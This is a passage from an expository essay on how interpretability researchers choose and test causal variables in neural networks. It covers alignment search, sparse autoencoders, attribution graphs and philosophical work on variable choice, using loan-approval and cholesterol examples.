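The researchers concluded that Alpaca checks the amount against the limits. An alignment found with one price range worked equally well with another (0.95), and adding irrelevant text to the prompt lowered the accuracy only slightly. In a network with random weights, the search reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and the alignments it found fell to 0% in the same follow-up checks.

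In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used the method to overturn an expectation about how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, and small networks trained on clock-like arithmetic compute with circles, so it was natural to expect that Llama moves around the circle of months.

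The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the number. Copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Such interventions succeeded more than 95% of the time just before a block of neurons in layer 18, compared with about 8% for guessing a month at random. Their accuracy fell by about 80 points immediately after that block, which suggests that the model had by then used the month to work out the answer.

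The results looked much the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so the researchers tried another hypothesis, that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only then converts 14 to February. If so, copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. Copying the state from the August question into a sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never made it name a month. The finding also explains some of the model's mistakes. For questions about months that it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had computed the correct sum in 63% of interventions but failed to convert it to a month.

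Other hypotheses find no support. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for an obvious variable in four-digit arithmetic, the carry from one column to the next. In two versions of a model, the best alignments scored 1.6% and 12.5% on new problems. The models may still have such a variable, since Wu and colleagues point out that a search can fail because a network carries a variable in a form that no rotation isolates. Although a high score on new inputs is good evidence for a hypothesis, a low score may only mean that the search was in the wrong place or used the wrong kind of map.

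### What a successful test explains

Chang's remaining complaint about neurons was that nobody knows in advance what they stand for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue in effect that nobody needs to know this in advance. They argue that for a physical system to carry out a particular computation, the computation must be a causal abstraction of the system. The system may first need to be redescribed in new variables by a translation that loses no information, such as a rotation. On this view, what a part of the system means depends largely on its causal role.

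Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and must say whether both pairs match or both differ. A hypothesis about how the child does this includes a variable B for "the two faces have the same expression". A state in the child's brain represents this if it carries information about the expressions, the child uses that information to answer, and the state can be wrong. It would be wrong, for example, if something switched it to "different" while both faces were smiling, and the child then gave the wrong answer. As long as the inputs and outputs already have meanings, experiments can establish which variables lie between them.

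This is a strong reply to Chang, because it makes the interpretation a result of the inquiry. In the loan case, income, credit score and approval already have meanings, and an auditor can discover that some state of the network depends on the first two and determines the third. But the tests don't justify labelling that state "likely to repay", because a state meaning "meets the bank's criteria" would have the same role. To distinguish the two, the auditor would need a richer model, perhaps one in which the network also uses the state to predict defaults.

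Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, with no limit on the translation, almost any network implements any algorithm under their definition. They reply that a true claim about what a network computes may still be a poor explanation, because a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. If the child compares relations, they should also cope when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. Likewise, a language model that checks a price against two limits should do so whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict performance on such variations. An auditor also needs an explanation that predicts new cases, because an account of the applications already tested is of little use if it fails on next month's.

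Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further and propose treating the explanatory object itself as a hypothesis. The explanatory object is the kind of thing that does the explaining, such as a single neuron, a group of connected components, or a pattern across a population of neurons. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organized at whatever level their method examines. Studies of the prefrontal cortex show why this is risky, since researchers could still read off what task an animal was doing after they excluded every neuron that responded selectively to it.

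Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing neighbouring levels. After finding a neuron that seems to carry a variable, investigators should check whether the rest of the population carries it too. Hu and colleagues also warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change. Investigators should say in advance which intermediate quantities should change and which should not, and reconsider their choice of level after seeing the results. The paper reports no new experiments, but its advice fits cases like the entailment variable, where the first successful hypothesis was not the best one.

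### Where the hypotheses come from

All these tests start from someone's idea of what the network might be doing. Geiger, Lu and colleagues recommend adapting hypotheses from linguistics and cognitive science, and the four models of Alpaca are ways a person might check a price. Wu and colleagues admit that they are "limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves". In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) object that people can propose a procedure for two-digit addition because they have mastered it, but can't propose one for a network that predicts how proteins fold, because nobody knows a procedure that would work. Even when there are candidates, testing them one by one takes a lot of work.

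This objection restores part of the circularity problem. The auditor no longer needs to know the variables in advance, but must still be able to think of the right ones. The Llama study doesn't remove this worry, because the hypothesis that replaced the expected one, ordinary addition, was just as familiar. If a bank's network relied on a combination of spending patterns for which nobody has a concept, no one would propose it, and every test of a familiar variable might produce a middling score.

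A middling score can still be informative. Suppose the auditor of the small bank network wrongly aligns P with n₁ alone. The 8 possible applicants give 64 pairs of base and source, and the prediction holds for 51 of them (80%), compared with 40 for a location with no influence. All 13 failures involve the same applicant, the one with a high income and a good credit score who does not own a home. The auditor can infer that the network handles such applicants somewhere else, and look for n₂.

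Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, make this kind of diagnosis systematic. They link two inputs whenever copying the state from either one to the other gives the predicted result, then look for a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The hypothesis works within that set, and the remaining question is what distinguishes those inputs from the rest.

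They tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, after training it to evaluate "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each letter stands for a simple fact about the input. A network could get the same answers by computing "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", so its method can't be determined from its answers alone. They deliberately began with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer and no intermediate variables. At one location in the middle of the network, the final answer scored about 0.78. It worked mostly on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer depended only on o₃. This suggested that "o₁ and o₂" was a missing variable, and it scored almost perfectly when tested elsewhere in the network. Repeating the procedure on a weaker signal for the new variable revealed o₁ as a further component.

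So a failed test can suggest what to try next, contrary to the objection. But the example is easy in that the researchers knew o₁, o₂ and o₃ from the start and could describe the two groups of inputs in those terms. They also trained a classifier to separate the groups using features that an algorithm (a sparse autoencoder) extracted from the network, and its predictions largely agreed with the original grouping. A person still had to recognise what the inputs in each group had in common, which could be hard with real loan applications.

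Candidate variables can also come from a preliminary analysis of the network's behaviour. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses a simpler surrogate analysis to identify cues that might drive a language model's comparisons, such as the difference between two numbers or between their units. It then uses distributed alignment search to test whether the model represents those cues internally and uses them. This reduces the guesswork, although the surrogate can find only cues that its design allows.

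Saulus and colleagues aim to learn the high-level variables from measurements of the low-level ones, without proposing a model first. They assume that the many low-level variables influence one another only through a few hidden factors. With 1,000 neurons, there are up to a million possible causal arrows if the neurons affect one another directly, but only 20,000 if every influence passes through 10 factors. They prove that a model of such factors is a causal abstraction of the low-level system. To recover the factors, they also assume that each factor has some low-level variables that influence only that factor, and some that only that factor influences. They checked the theory on simulated systems whose factors they knew, and examined what the method learned from a network trained on arithmetic.

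The method finds factors without anyone first guessing what they mean. Instead, it relies on an assumption about how the whole network is organized, and someone still has to work out what each factor stands for.

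## The view that the variables can be learned from the network

Saulus and colleagues' method belongs to a family of methods in which an algorithm extracts candidate variables from a network's activity. This approach is the third reply to Chang, and it is attractive because an algorithm might find variables that nobody could have proposed. But one can describe the same activity in endlessly many ways, so the algorithm needs a criterion for choosing among them.

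### Neurons with several meanings

Single neurons would be the simplest variables to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers who inspected earlier networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition.

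Suppose that two neurons in a bank's network carry three facts about an applicant. A missed payment produces the state (1, 0), a recent change of address produces (0, 1), and self-employment produces (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active both for people who missed a payment and for the self-employed, so its value alone does not show which fact the network has registered. The values of both neurons usually do show this, provided that the three facts rarely occur together. Even so, the state (0.6, 0.8) could mean either self-employment at strength 1, or a missed payment at strength 0.6 and a change of address at strength 0.8.

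### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder settles such cases by preferring descriptions with little in them. It takes an internal state a, which is a list of the neurons' values at some point in the network. An encoder φ turns a into a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than a and mostly zeros. A decoder ψ then tries to rebuild a. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

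‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the feature strengths, weighted by λ. The resulting directions are the learned features.

Both descriptions of (0.6, 0.8) rebuild the state exactly, so the first term is 0 for each. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for self-employment alone and 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.14 for the other two facts together, so the autoencoder selects self-employment. If this applicant had missed a payment and moved house, that would be the wrong answer. Sparsity is an assumption about how the network represents things, and we cannot confirm it from the reconstruction error.

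### An attribution graph from prompt to output

A causal model must specify how features depend on one another, which a list of features does not do. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic add these dependencies with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. While an autoencoder reconstructs its own input, the transcoder takes the state that enters a layer of neurons and predicts what the neurons in that layer and later ones will compute from it. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder's features gives a replacement model with the same overall layout and more readable parts.

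From this model they compute an attribution graph, which covers one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the likely outputs, and error nodes that make up the difference between the replacement model and the original. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is how strongly it feeds the target. The incoming edges add up to the target's input, and the target becomes active if its input passes a threshold. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature of strength 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature of strength 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8, for a total of 2.3. Without "Texas" the total would be 0.8. Each feature thus has an equation, and the graph amounts to a structural equation model whose variables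 an algorithm has supplied.

The sums are this simple only because the researchers hold the language model's attention pattern for the prompt fixed. This pattern determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

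The researchers first pruned the graph, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then labelled the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". There is also a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate steps.

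To check the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" and "say Austin" weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

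The last result is the most convincing. It resembles an interchange intervention, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California. The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they look. The procedure holds the layers before a chosen point at their altered values, which guarantees agreement with the graph up to that point. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the output.

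### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original half the time, on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. In a representative graph for that model, features supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, and 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt.

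The graph sometimes omits the part of the computation needed to explain a decision. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused it, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model choosing B because B was marked as the correct answer. Recognising 1945 as correct depended on attention, which the graph does not explain.

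Inactive features cause a further difficulty. Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises a name, so it may answer confidently because those features are inactive. The graph shows only active features unless the investigator adds others, and there are tens of millions of features, so the investigator needs some idea of which to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Similarly, if a bank's network refused applicants because some sign of reliability was absent, an auditor would have to guess which sign to look for or which applicants to compare.

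Finally, the replacement model may reach the same output through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues made the same intervention in the original model and in the replacement, with the replacement's errors corrected for the prompt, and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. A graph is therefore a set of hypotheses about the network, and experiments like the Sacramento one have to confirm each of them.

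### Why hidden variables need added assumptions

Causal representation learning studies when data are enough to recover the hidden variables that produced them. Its central lesson is that, without additional structure, no method can recover such variables from observations alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, cites proofs of this from 1999 and 2019.

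The reason is easy to see in an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. Suppose a bank's network carries two quantities, c₁ for the stability of an applicant's income and c₂ for the applicant's debt. Someone else could describe the same states with

u = c₁ + c₂

v = c₁ − c₂

Since c₁ = (u + v)/2 and c₂ = (u − v)/2, a decoder can rebuild every state exactly from either pair, and more data of the same kind will never favour one pair over the other. The choice matters for causal questions because raising u while holding v fixed changes both income stability and debt. A sparsity penalty excludes many such mixtures, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that different sparse descriptions can still score about equally well, and autoencoders trained on the same network often produce different descriptions.

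Choosing among sets of variables that fit the data equally well requires further evidence or assumptions. An investigator may have samples from before and after an intervention, or data from several environments in which different variables shift. Differences between contexts or moments in time can also help, even without a deliberate intervention. Or the investigator may assume something about the variables, for instance that they are statistically independent or that only a few change at once. Proofs in this field usually combine several of these.

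### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts. Their example is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Five concepts describe each text, but only three of them differ between the two: the opening adjective, the colour and the texture. The method subtracts one text's internal state from the other's, which leaves a difference δ, and trains an encoder r and a decoder q to minimise the average of

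‖δ − q(r(δ))‖²

subject to a limit β on the average number of non-zero entries in r(δ). (In practice the researchers limit the sum of the entries' sizes, which is easier to optimise.) Nobody tells the algorithm which concepts changed.

In the bank example, if two applications differ only in income stability, by 1 unit, then c₁ changes by 1 and c₂ by 0, whereas u and v both change by 1. The limit favours describing the difference with c₁ and c₂ because that takes one change instead of two. But if stability and debt always changed together, by unrelated amounts, both descriptions would need two changes and the limit would not favour either. If stability and debt always changed by the same amount, only u would change, and the method would select the mixture.

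The guarantee therefore rests on four assumptions:

- The internal state is a linear function of the concepts.
- Different combinations of changes in the concepts produce different changes in the state, which requires the state to have at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts.
- The changes are diverse enough that no combination of concepts is left out.
- For every concept, some pairs leave it unchanged, and between them those pairs change all the others. The amounts also vary continuously, so that two concepts do not change in a fixed ratio.

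Given these, and with β equal to the true average number of changes, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers every varying concept up to order and scale. The algorithm can separate colour from texture, but its output doesn't show which is which or what units to measure them in. The guarantee can hold even when every pair changes all the concepts but one, so the texts in a pair don't have to be similar. The algorithm cannot recover a concept that never changes within a pair.

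The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, using a score that equals 1 when each learned variable lines up with one labelled concept. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, a large published set of sparse autoencoders, and 0.77 for a probe trained on the labels. Its advantage over GemmaScope was smaller on more realistic texts. For whether a model refuses a request, the method scored 0.62, GemmaScope 0.61 and the probe 0.90. This would be expected if real texts meet the assumptions only roughly.

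The proof also assumes that the number of varying concepts is known, which is rarely the case. The experiments used many more learned variables than there were concepts, and a separate test found that this substantially lowered the score but made interventions on the model more accurate. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues do not claim that their method is better in general. Their main contribution is to state the conditions under which a learned variable corresponds to a single concept.

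### What the investigator can do to the network

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want all researchers who study the insides of networks to state such conditions and say which question their evidence answers. For example, a researcher studying why a language model refuses some requests can ask whether an internal state predicts refusal, whether changing the state changes how often the model refuses, or whether a different state would have led the model to refuse one particular request. Evidence that answers one of these questions does not establish an answer to the next. When Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than what the method had shown.

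They hold that intervention experiments cannot answer the third question without a structural model. This is stricter than necessary for the network's own neurons, because the program is already such a model. Their warning still applies to a high-level variable like P (likely to repay), because the program contains no equation for it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a more original proposal about what it means to find a variable. Causal representation learning usually assumes that there is a true set of hidden variables, but nobody has such a list for a trained network. They suggest asking what an investigator can discover with the interactions available, which they call affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, an investigator whose texts always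 change in topic and sentiment together cannot separate the two, but could with evidence from a new kind of interaction.

On this view, the variables are more like coordinates than objects, so two sets that behave identically under every available interaction are equally good. How finely an investigator must distinguish between sets depends on the task. Someone who only wants to predict approval from the bank's internal state can use either u and v or c₁ and c₂, but someone who wants to change only the recorded debt cannot treat the two pairs as interchangeable.

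This makes the third reply more modest and easier to defend. It also means that the variables cannot be learned from the network without further input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that human guidance that does not enter through labels enters through the choice of interactions and the interpretation of the results.

### Variables made of roles and fillers

All the methods described so far treat a variable as one direction, or a few, in the network's activity. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that directions are often the wrong unit. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up a direction for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. A bank's network has the same problem if an application lists two incomes, since it must keep track of which belongs to the applicant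 and which to the guarantor.

McCoy and colleagues propose that networks represent such structures as fillers (the words or the amounts) bound to roles (subject and object, or applicant and guarantor). Each filler and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a matrix for the pair, and the matrices add up to represent the whole. Let cats be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave out the verb. With fillers as rows and roles as columns:

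| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats chase dogs": cats | 1 | 0 |
| "Cats chase dogs": dogs | 0 | 1 |
| "Dogs chase cats": cats | 0 | 1 |
| "Dogs chase cats": dogs | 1 | 0 |

The totals now differ. In a real network, a further linear transformation would mix the entries, so nobody could read the structure off the neurons.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a model of this form to imitate a network's internal states, replaced the originals with the imitations, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. Their fullest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. With the imitations, its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. An imitation that recorded which words were present but not their roles did worse on every task.

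They also edited parts of the structure. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, it gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. When the researchers edited only the states for the word in question, replacing a filler still worked nearly as well, but changing a role worked much less often. Information about structure seems to be spread over the states for many words, so an investigator who examined one place at a time could miss it.

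McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network has a separate feature for each pairing, such as "cats as subject". In the lists of nouns they used with seven language models, 300 nouns could occupy 12 positions, which would take 3,600 such features instead of 312 vectors, one for each noun and position. They withheld some pairings while training the imitation. If the network stored each pairing separately, the imitation could only guess how to represent the missing ones. With n unfamiliar pairings, it would be right at most once in n! attempts, or one in six for three pairings. It did substantially better than that on inputs with several unfamiliar pairings, for all seven models and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

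This is strong evidence against treating every variable as a single direction. It does not show which roles a network uses, because a rich set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. The researchers also chose the roles, and for GPT-OSS they wrote a separate procedure to assign them for each task. An earlier version of the method learned roles for smaller networks, so this limit may not be permanent. But McCoy and colleagues note that even methods that learn without labels assume which parts of a network to study, and that a wrong assumption ruins the analysis.

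### Knowing what kind of thing to look for

Chang's second premise was that a modeller must know the relevant variables and how they are related. An investigator who learns the variables from the network needs to know only what kind of thing a variable is, such as a direction that is rarely active, a concept that can change while others stay the same, or a filler in a role. This is far less than Chang's premise requires, but it gives the investigator some way to recognise a variable on finding it, which the searcher in Meno's paradox lacks. The same assumption also applies to every decision a network makes, and researchers can test it on networks whose variables they already know.

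The comparison fails in one respect, because someone who is wrong about what keys look like finds nothing, while an autoencoder always returns a list of features. If a bank's network binds incomes to roles, the autoencoder will still describe the network's states as sums of separate directions, and some of those directions may seem to make sense. Only interventions and new cases can then show that this description is wrong.

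People also have to interpret the features, and they do so using concepts they already have. Ameisen and colleagues labelled their features by hand and sometimes mislabelled them, even in arithmetic. Based on examples of text, they thought one feature represented sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct this because there are only 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, so they could plot the feature's response to all of them. Nobody can plot a feature's response to every possible loan application. Automatic scores for labels offer little protection against such mistakes, since they can be high even for networks with random weights.

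The features may also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", yet no single feature was active on all twelve. The researchers therefore had to group features by hand, and no automatic method they tried could replace their judgement. In the Dallas example, they could recognise the "Texas" group because they already knew where Dallas is.

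Intervening on a feature works whether or not anyone has named it. An auditor could report that suppressing feature 20,417 would have reversed a refusal. That would be a causal explanation of a sort, but useless to the applicant. People can sometimes learn a concept they lack. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite work in which chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero, the kind of help Chang's chess player wanted. A refused applicant is less able to study a new concept and needs a reason in terms that the bank and a court already understand.

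## How far the answer depends on the variables chosen

An auditor can describe the same network in terms of its neurons, features extracted by an algorithm, or concepts a court would recognise. If every reasonable choice of variables led to the same causal answers, the circularity problem would be mild, because the auditor could start from any of them.

Some choices of variables make little difference. The loan model with P (likely to repay) and the shorter one without it agree about what a higher income would have changed. Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, treats two models with different variables as equivalent when they agree on all the essential causal information that their common variables can express. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) shows that dropping some variables from a linear model, whose equations only multiply variables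 by constants and add the results, leaves a smaller linear model that makes the same predictions about the others, whether one observes them or intervenes on them. So leaving variables out is often harmless for someone who asks only what would happen to the rest, but merging variables is riskier.

### The effect of total cholesterol

In the diet example, raising total cholesterol increased or reduced the risk of heart disease, depending on whether the diet added LDL or HDL. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through the case with invented probabilities:

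| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a drug raises a patient's total cholesterol from low to medium. The risk falls from 0.4 to 0.1 if the drug raises HDL but doubles to 0.8 if it raises LDL, so raising total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on risk.

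Data may not reveal the problem. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. About 61% of those with a medium total therefore have heart disease, but this figure is wrong for both kinds of drug. A randomised trial would also produce a definite number, and its results would not show that the number depended on how the drug worked. Spirtes and Scheines think an honest answer would be both values, "can't tell", or the values weighted by how likely each way of raising the total is.

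Merging two variables into one can make an algorithm infer causation in the wrong direction. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) suppose that HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and researchers measure only the two diseases and total cholesterol. The diseases are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same total, because someone with a medium total and low HDL must have high LDL. Standard search algorithms take this pattern to indicate a common effect, so they would infer that the two diseases cause cholesterol.

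### One system with two sets of arrows

Total cholesterol discards information, since nobody can recover LDL and HDL from their sum. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that the arrows can change even when nothing is lost. Let x₁ cause x₂:

x₁ = e₁

x₂ = 3x₁ + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent outside influences. Now define two new variables:

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

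The translation works in both directions, because x₁ = (2y₁ − y₂)/3 and x₂ = (2y₂ − y₁)/3. To find equations for the new variables, Spirtes lets each variable respond to the values of a moment before and waits for the system to settle. The result is

y₁ = y₂ − f₁

y₂ = (4y₁ + f₂)/3

where f₁ = 2e₁ + e₂ and f₂ = e₁ + 2e₂. If e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0, the first model gives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so y₁ = 5 and y₂ = 7. The second model gives the same values, since 7 − 2 = 5 and (20 + 1)/3 = 7. But in the first model the influence runs one way, and in the second y₁ and y₂ affect each other.

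Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models in general. Write the variables as a list x, the coefficients as a matrix B and the outside influences as e. Any invertible matrix T then defines new variables y:

x = Bx + e

y = Tx

y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te

The last line follows from the first two. In Spirtes's example, B has one non-zero entry, the 3, and the rows of TBT⁻¹ are (2, −1) and (4, −2). Rearranging so that no variable appears in its own equation gives the equations for y₁ and y₂ above. Eberhardt notes that the two matrices have the same eigenvalues (the numbers that determine whether the system settles), so one cannot dismiss the new description on the ground that it never reaches an equilibrium.

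The two descriptions also differ in what counts as changing a single variable. Spirtes takes two particles that do not affect each other, at positions x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so that y₁ = 7 and y₂ = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes y₁ to 3 and y₂ to 6, so in terms of y₁ and y₂, this action changes two variables. Lowering y₁ to 4 while leaving y₂ at 8 would require moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4 at the same time.

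Spirtes accepts that the positions may be the real variables for distant particles, because no reliable mechanism could coordinate the two moves without a signal faster than light. This argument does not extend to the many variables scientists study, such as inflation and gross domestic product, that do not occupy separate places. It also fails for neural networks. Neurons have separate addresses in memory, but an experimenter can overwrite as many as necessary in one step, and distributed alignment search relies on doing so to change one combination of neurons while leaving another alone.

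Perhaps the available actions could determine which variables to use. In *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting from a set of elementary actions, to avoid the circularity of needing a causal model to decide what counts as an intervention. An earlier version, *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), shows how a set of actions can determine a single causal graph for variables that count the balls of each label in an urn. This method requires someone to list the actions first. For a network, the list could contain "overwrite one neuron" or "shift the whole layer in one direction", and these choices lead to different variables.

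### Verdicts about actual causes

Choices of variables also affect verdicts about what caused one particular outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock showed this with the thrown rocks, where adding variables for who hit the bottle changed the answer. In that case the larger model was plainly better. McDonald discusses one in which the larger model seems worse. Someone pulls a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one, and both tracks lead to the station. With one variable for the train's route, the train arrives whatever the route, so pulling the lever did not cause its arrival. With a variable for each track, the equations are

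right = lever

left = 1 − lever

arrival = max(right, left)

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows us to hold fixed that the left-hand track was empty. With that held fixed, if no one had pulled the lever, the right-hand track would have been empty too, and no train would have arrived. The definition therefore counts pulling the lever as a cause of the train's arrival, which most people find absurd.

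McDonald argues that the second model is legitimate only if the tracks can be occupied or empty independently of each other. They can be if there could have been another train, but not if there must be exactly one. She calls the range of ways a situation might have gone its "modal profile", and holds that a model is accurate only relative to a modal profile.

A bank's system could have the same structure. Suppose it sends applicants over 60 to one scoring module and everyone else to another, and both modules would refuse a certain 65-year-old. Age did not cause the refusal if the causal model has one variable for the module used, but it did if the model has a variable for each module's refusal. Unlike in the train case, the second model can easily meet McDonald's condition, because the program may store the two results separately, which would let an experimenter set each to any value. The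 auditor should report both that age made no difference to the result and that it determined which module produced it.

Woodward originally defined causes relative to a variable set, but later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version on the grounds that the theory's purpose is to help people reason about how they could manipulate things. For an auditor, relativity is a minor problem as long as the report names the variables, because the two answers about the 65-year-old contradict each other only if the variables are left out.

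### Criteria for choosing variables

Even if no variable set is uniquely correct, some are better than others. In 2016 Woodward proposed to judge variables by how well they serve the aim of causal explanation. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists his seven criteria. The second column below considers what an investigator would need in order to apply each one:

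| Woodward's criterion | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| There is a clear answer about what would happen if someone manipulated the variable | A rule for which states count as which values |
| Manipulating it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest | Tests of different ways to produce the same value |
| One can manipulate it independently of the other variables' values | The definitions of the variables and a view of what is possible |
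| The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition | A proposed causal graph, and data |
| The relationships are as close to deterministic as possible | Proposed equations |
| The relationships are stable when background conditions change | Proposed equations, and tests in new conditions |
| The graph represents the causal dependencies accurately | The causal structure itself |

The causal Markov condition requires each variable to be statistically independent, given its direct causes, of everything except its own effects. Spirtes's particles are an example of how a bad choice of variables can violate it. Their positions are uncorrelated, but y₁ and y₂ are correlated, even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The condition also may not narrow the choice to one set of variables, since Spirtes notes that infinitely many sets satisfy it in linear systems with normally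 distributed noise.

Only the requirement that variables can be manipulated independently comes close to being usable before an investigator has any causal hypothesis. It excludes, for example, overlapping features like those in the food-assistance study. The other criteria help investigators compare candidate variables after some testing, so they support proposing variables and then revising them, but they do not supply the first proposal.

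In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong develops the criteria about manipulation. For Dong, an intervention on X is well-defined for a study of Y if X has a definite effect on Y and the researchers can identify that effect from the intervention with the resources they have. A variable may therefore be suitable for studying one effect but not another. Spirtes and Scheines note that if heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, changing the total would have a definite effect on heart disease, but not on a disease caused by HDL alone. Dong thinks a rigorous general definition is unlikely because suitability depends on each study's aims and data.

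Dong relies on laws or knowledge of mechanisms to judge whether an effect is definite. We can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away, though nobody can move it. We can use a network's program to work out the effect of any stated change to its neurons just as definitely, but we can't use it to determine which changes count as a change in creditworthiness.

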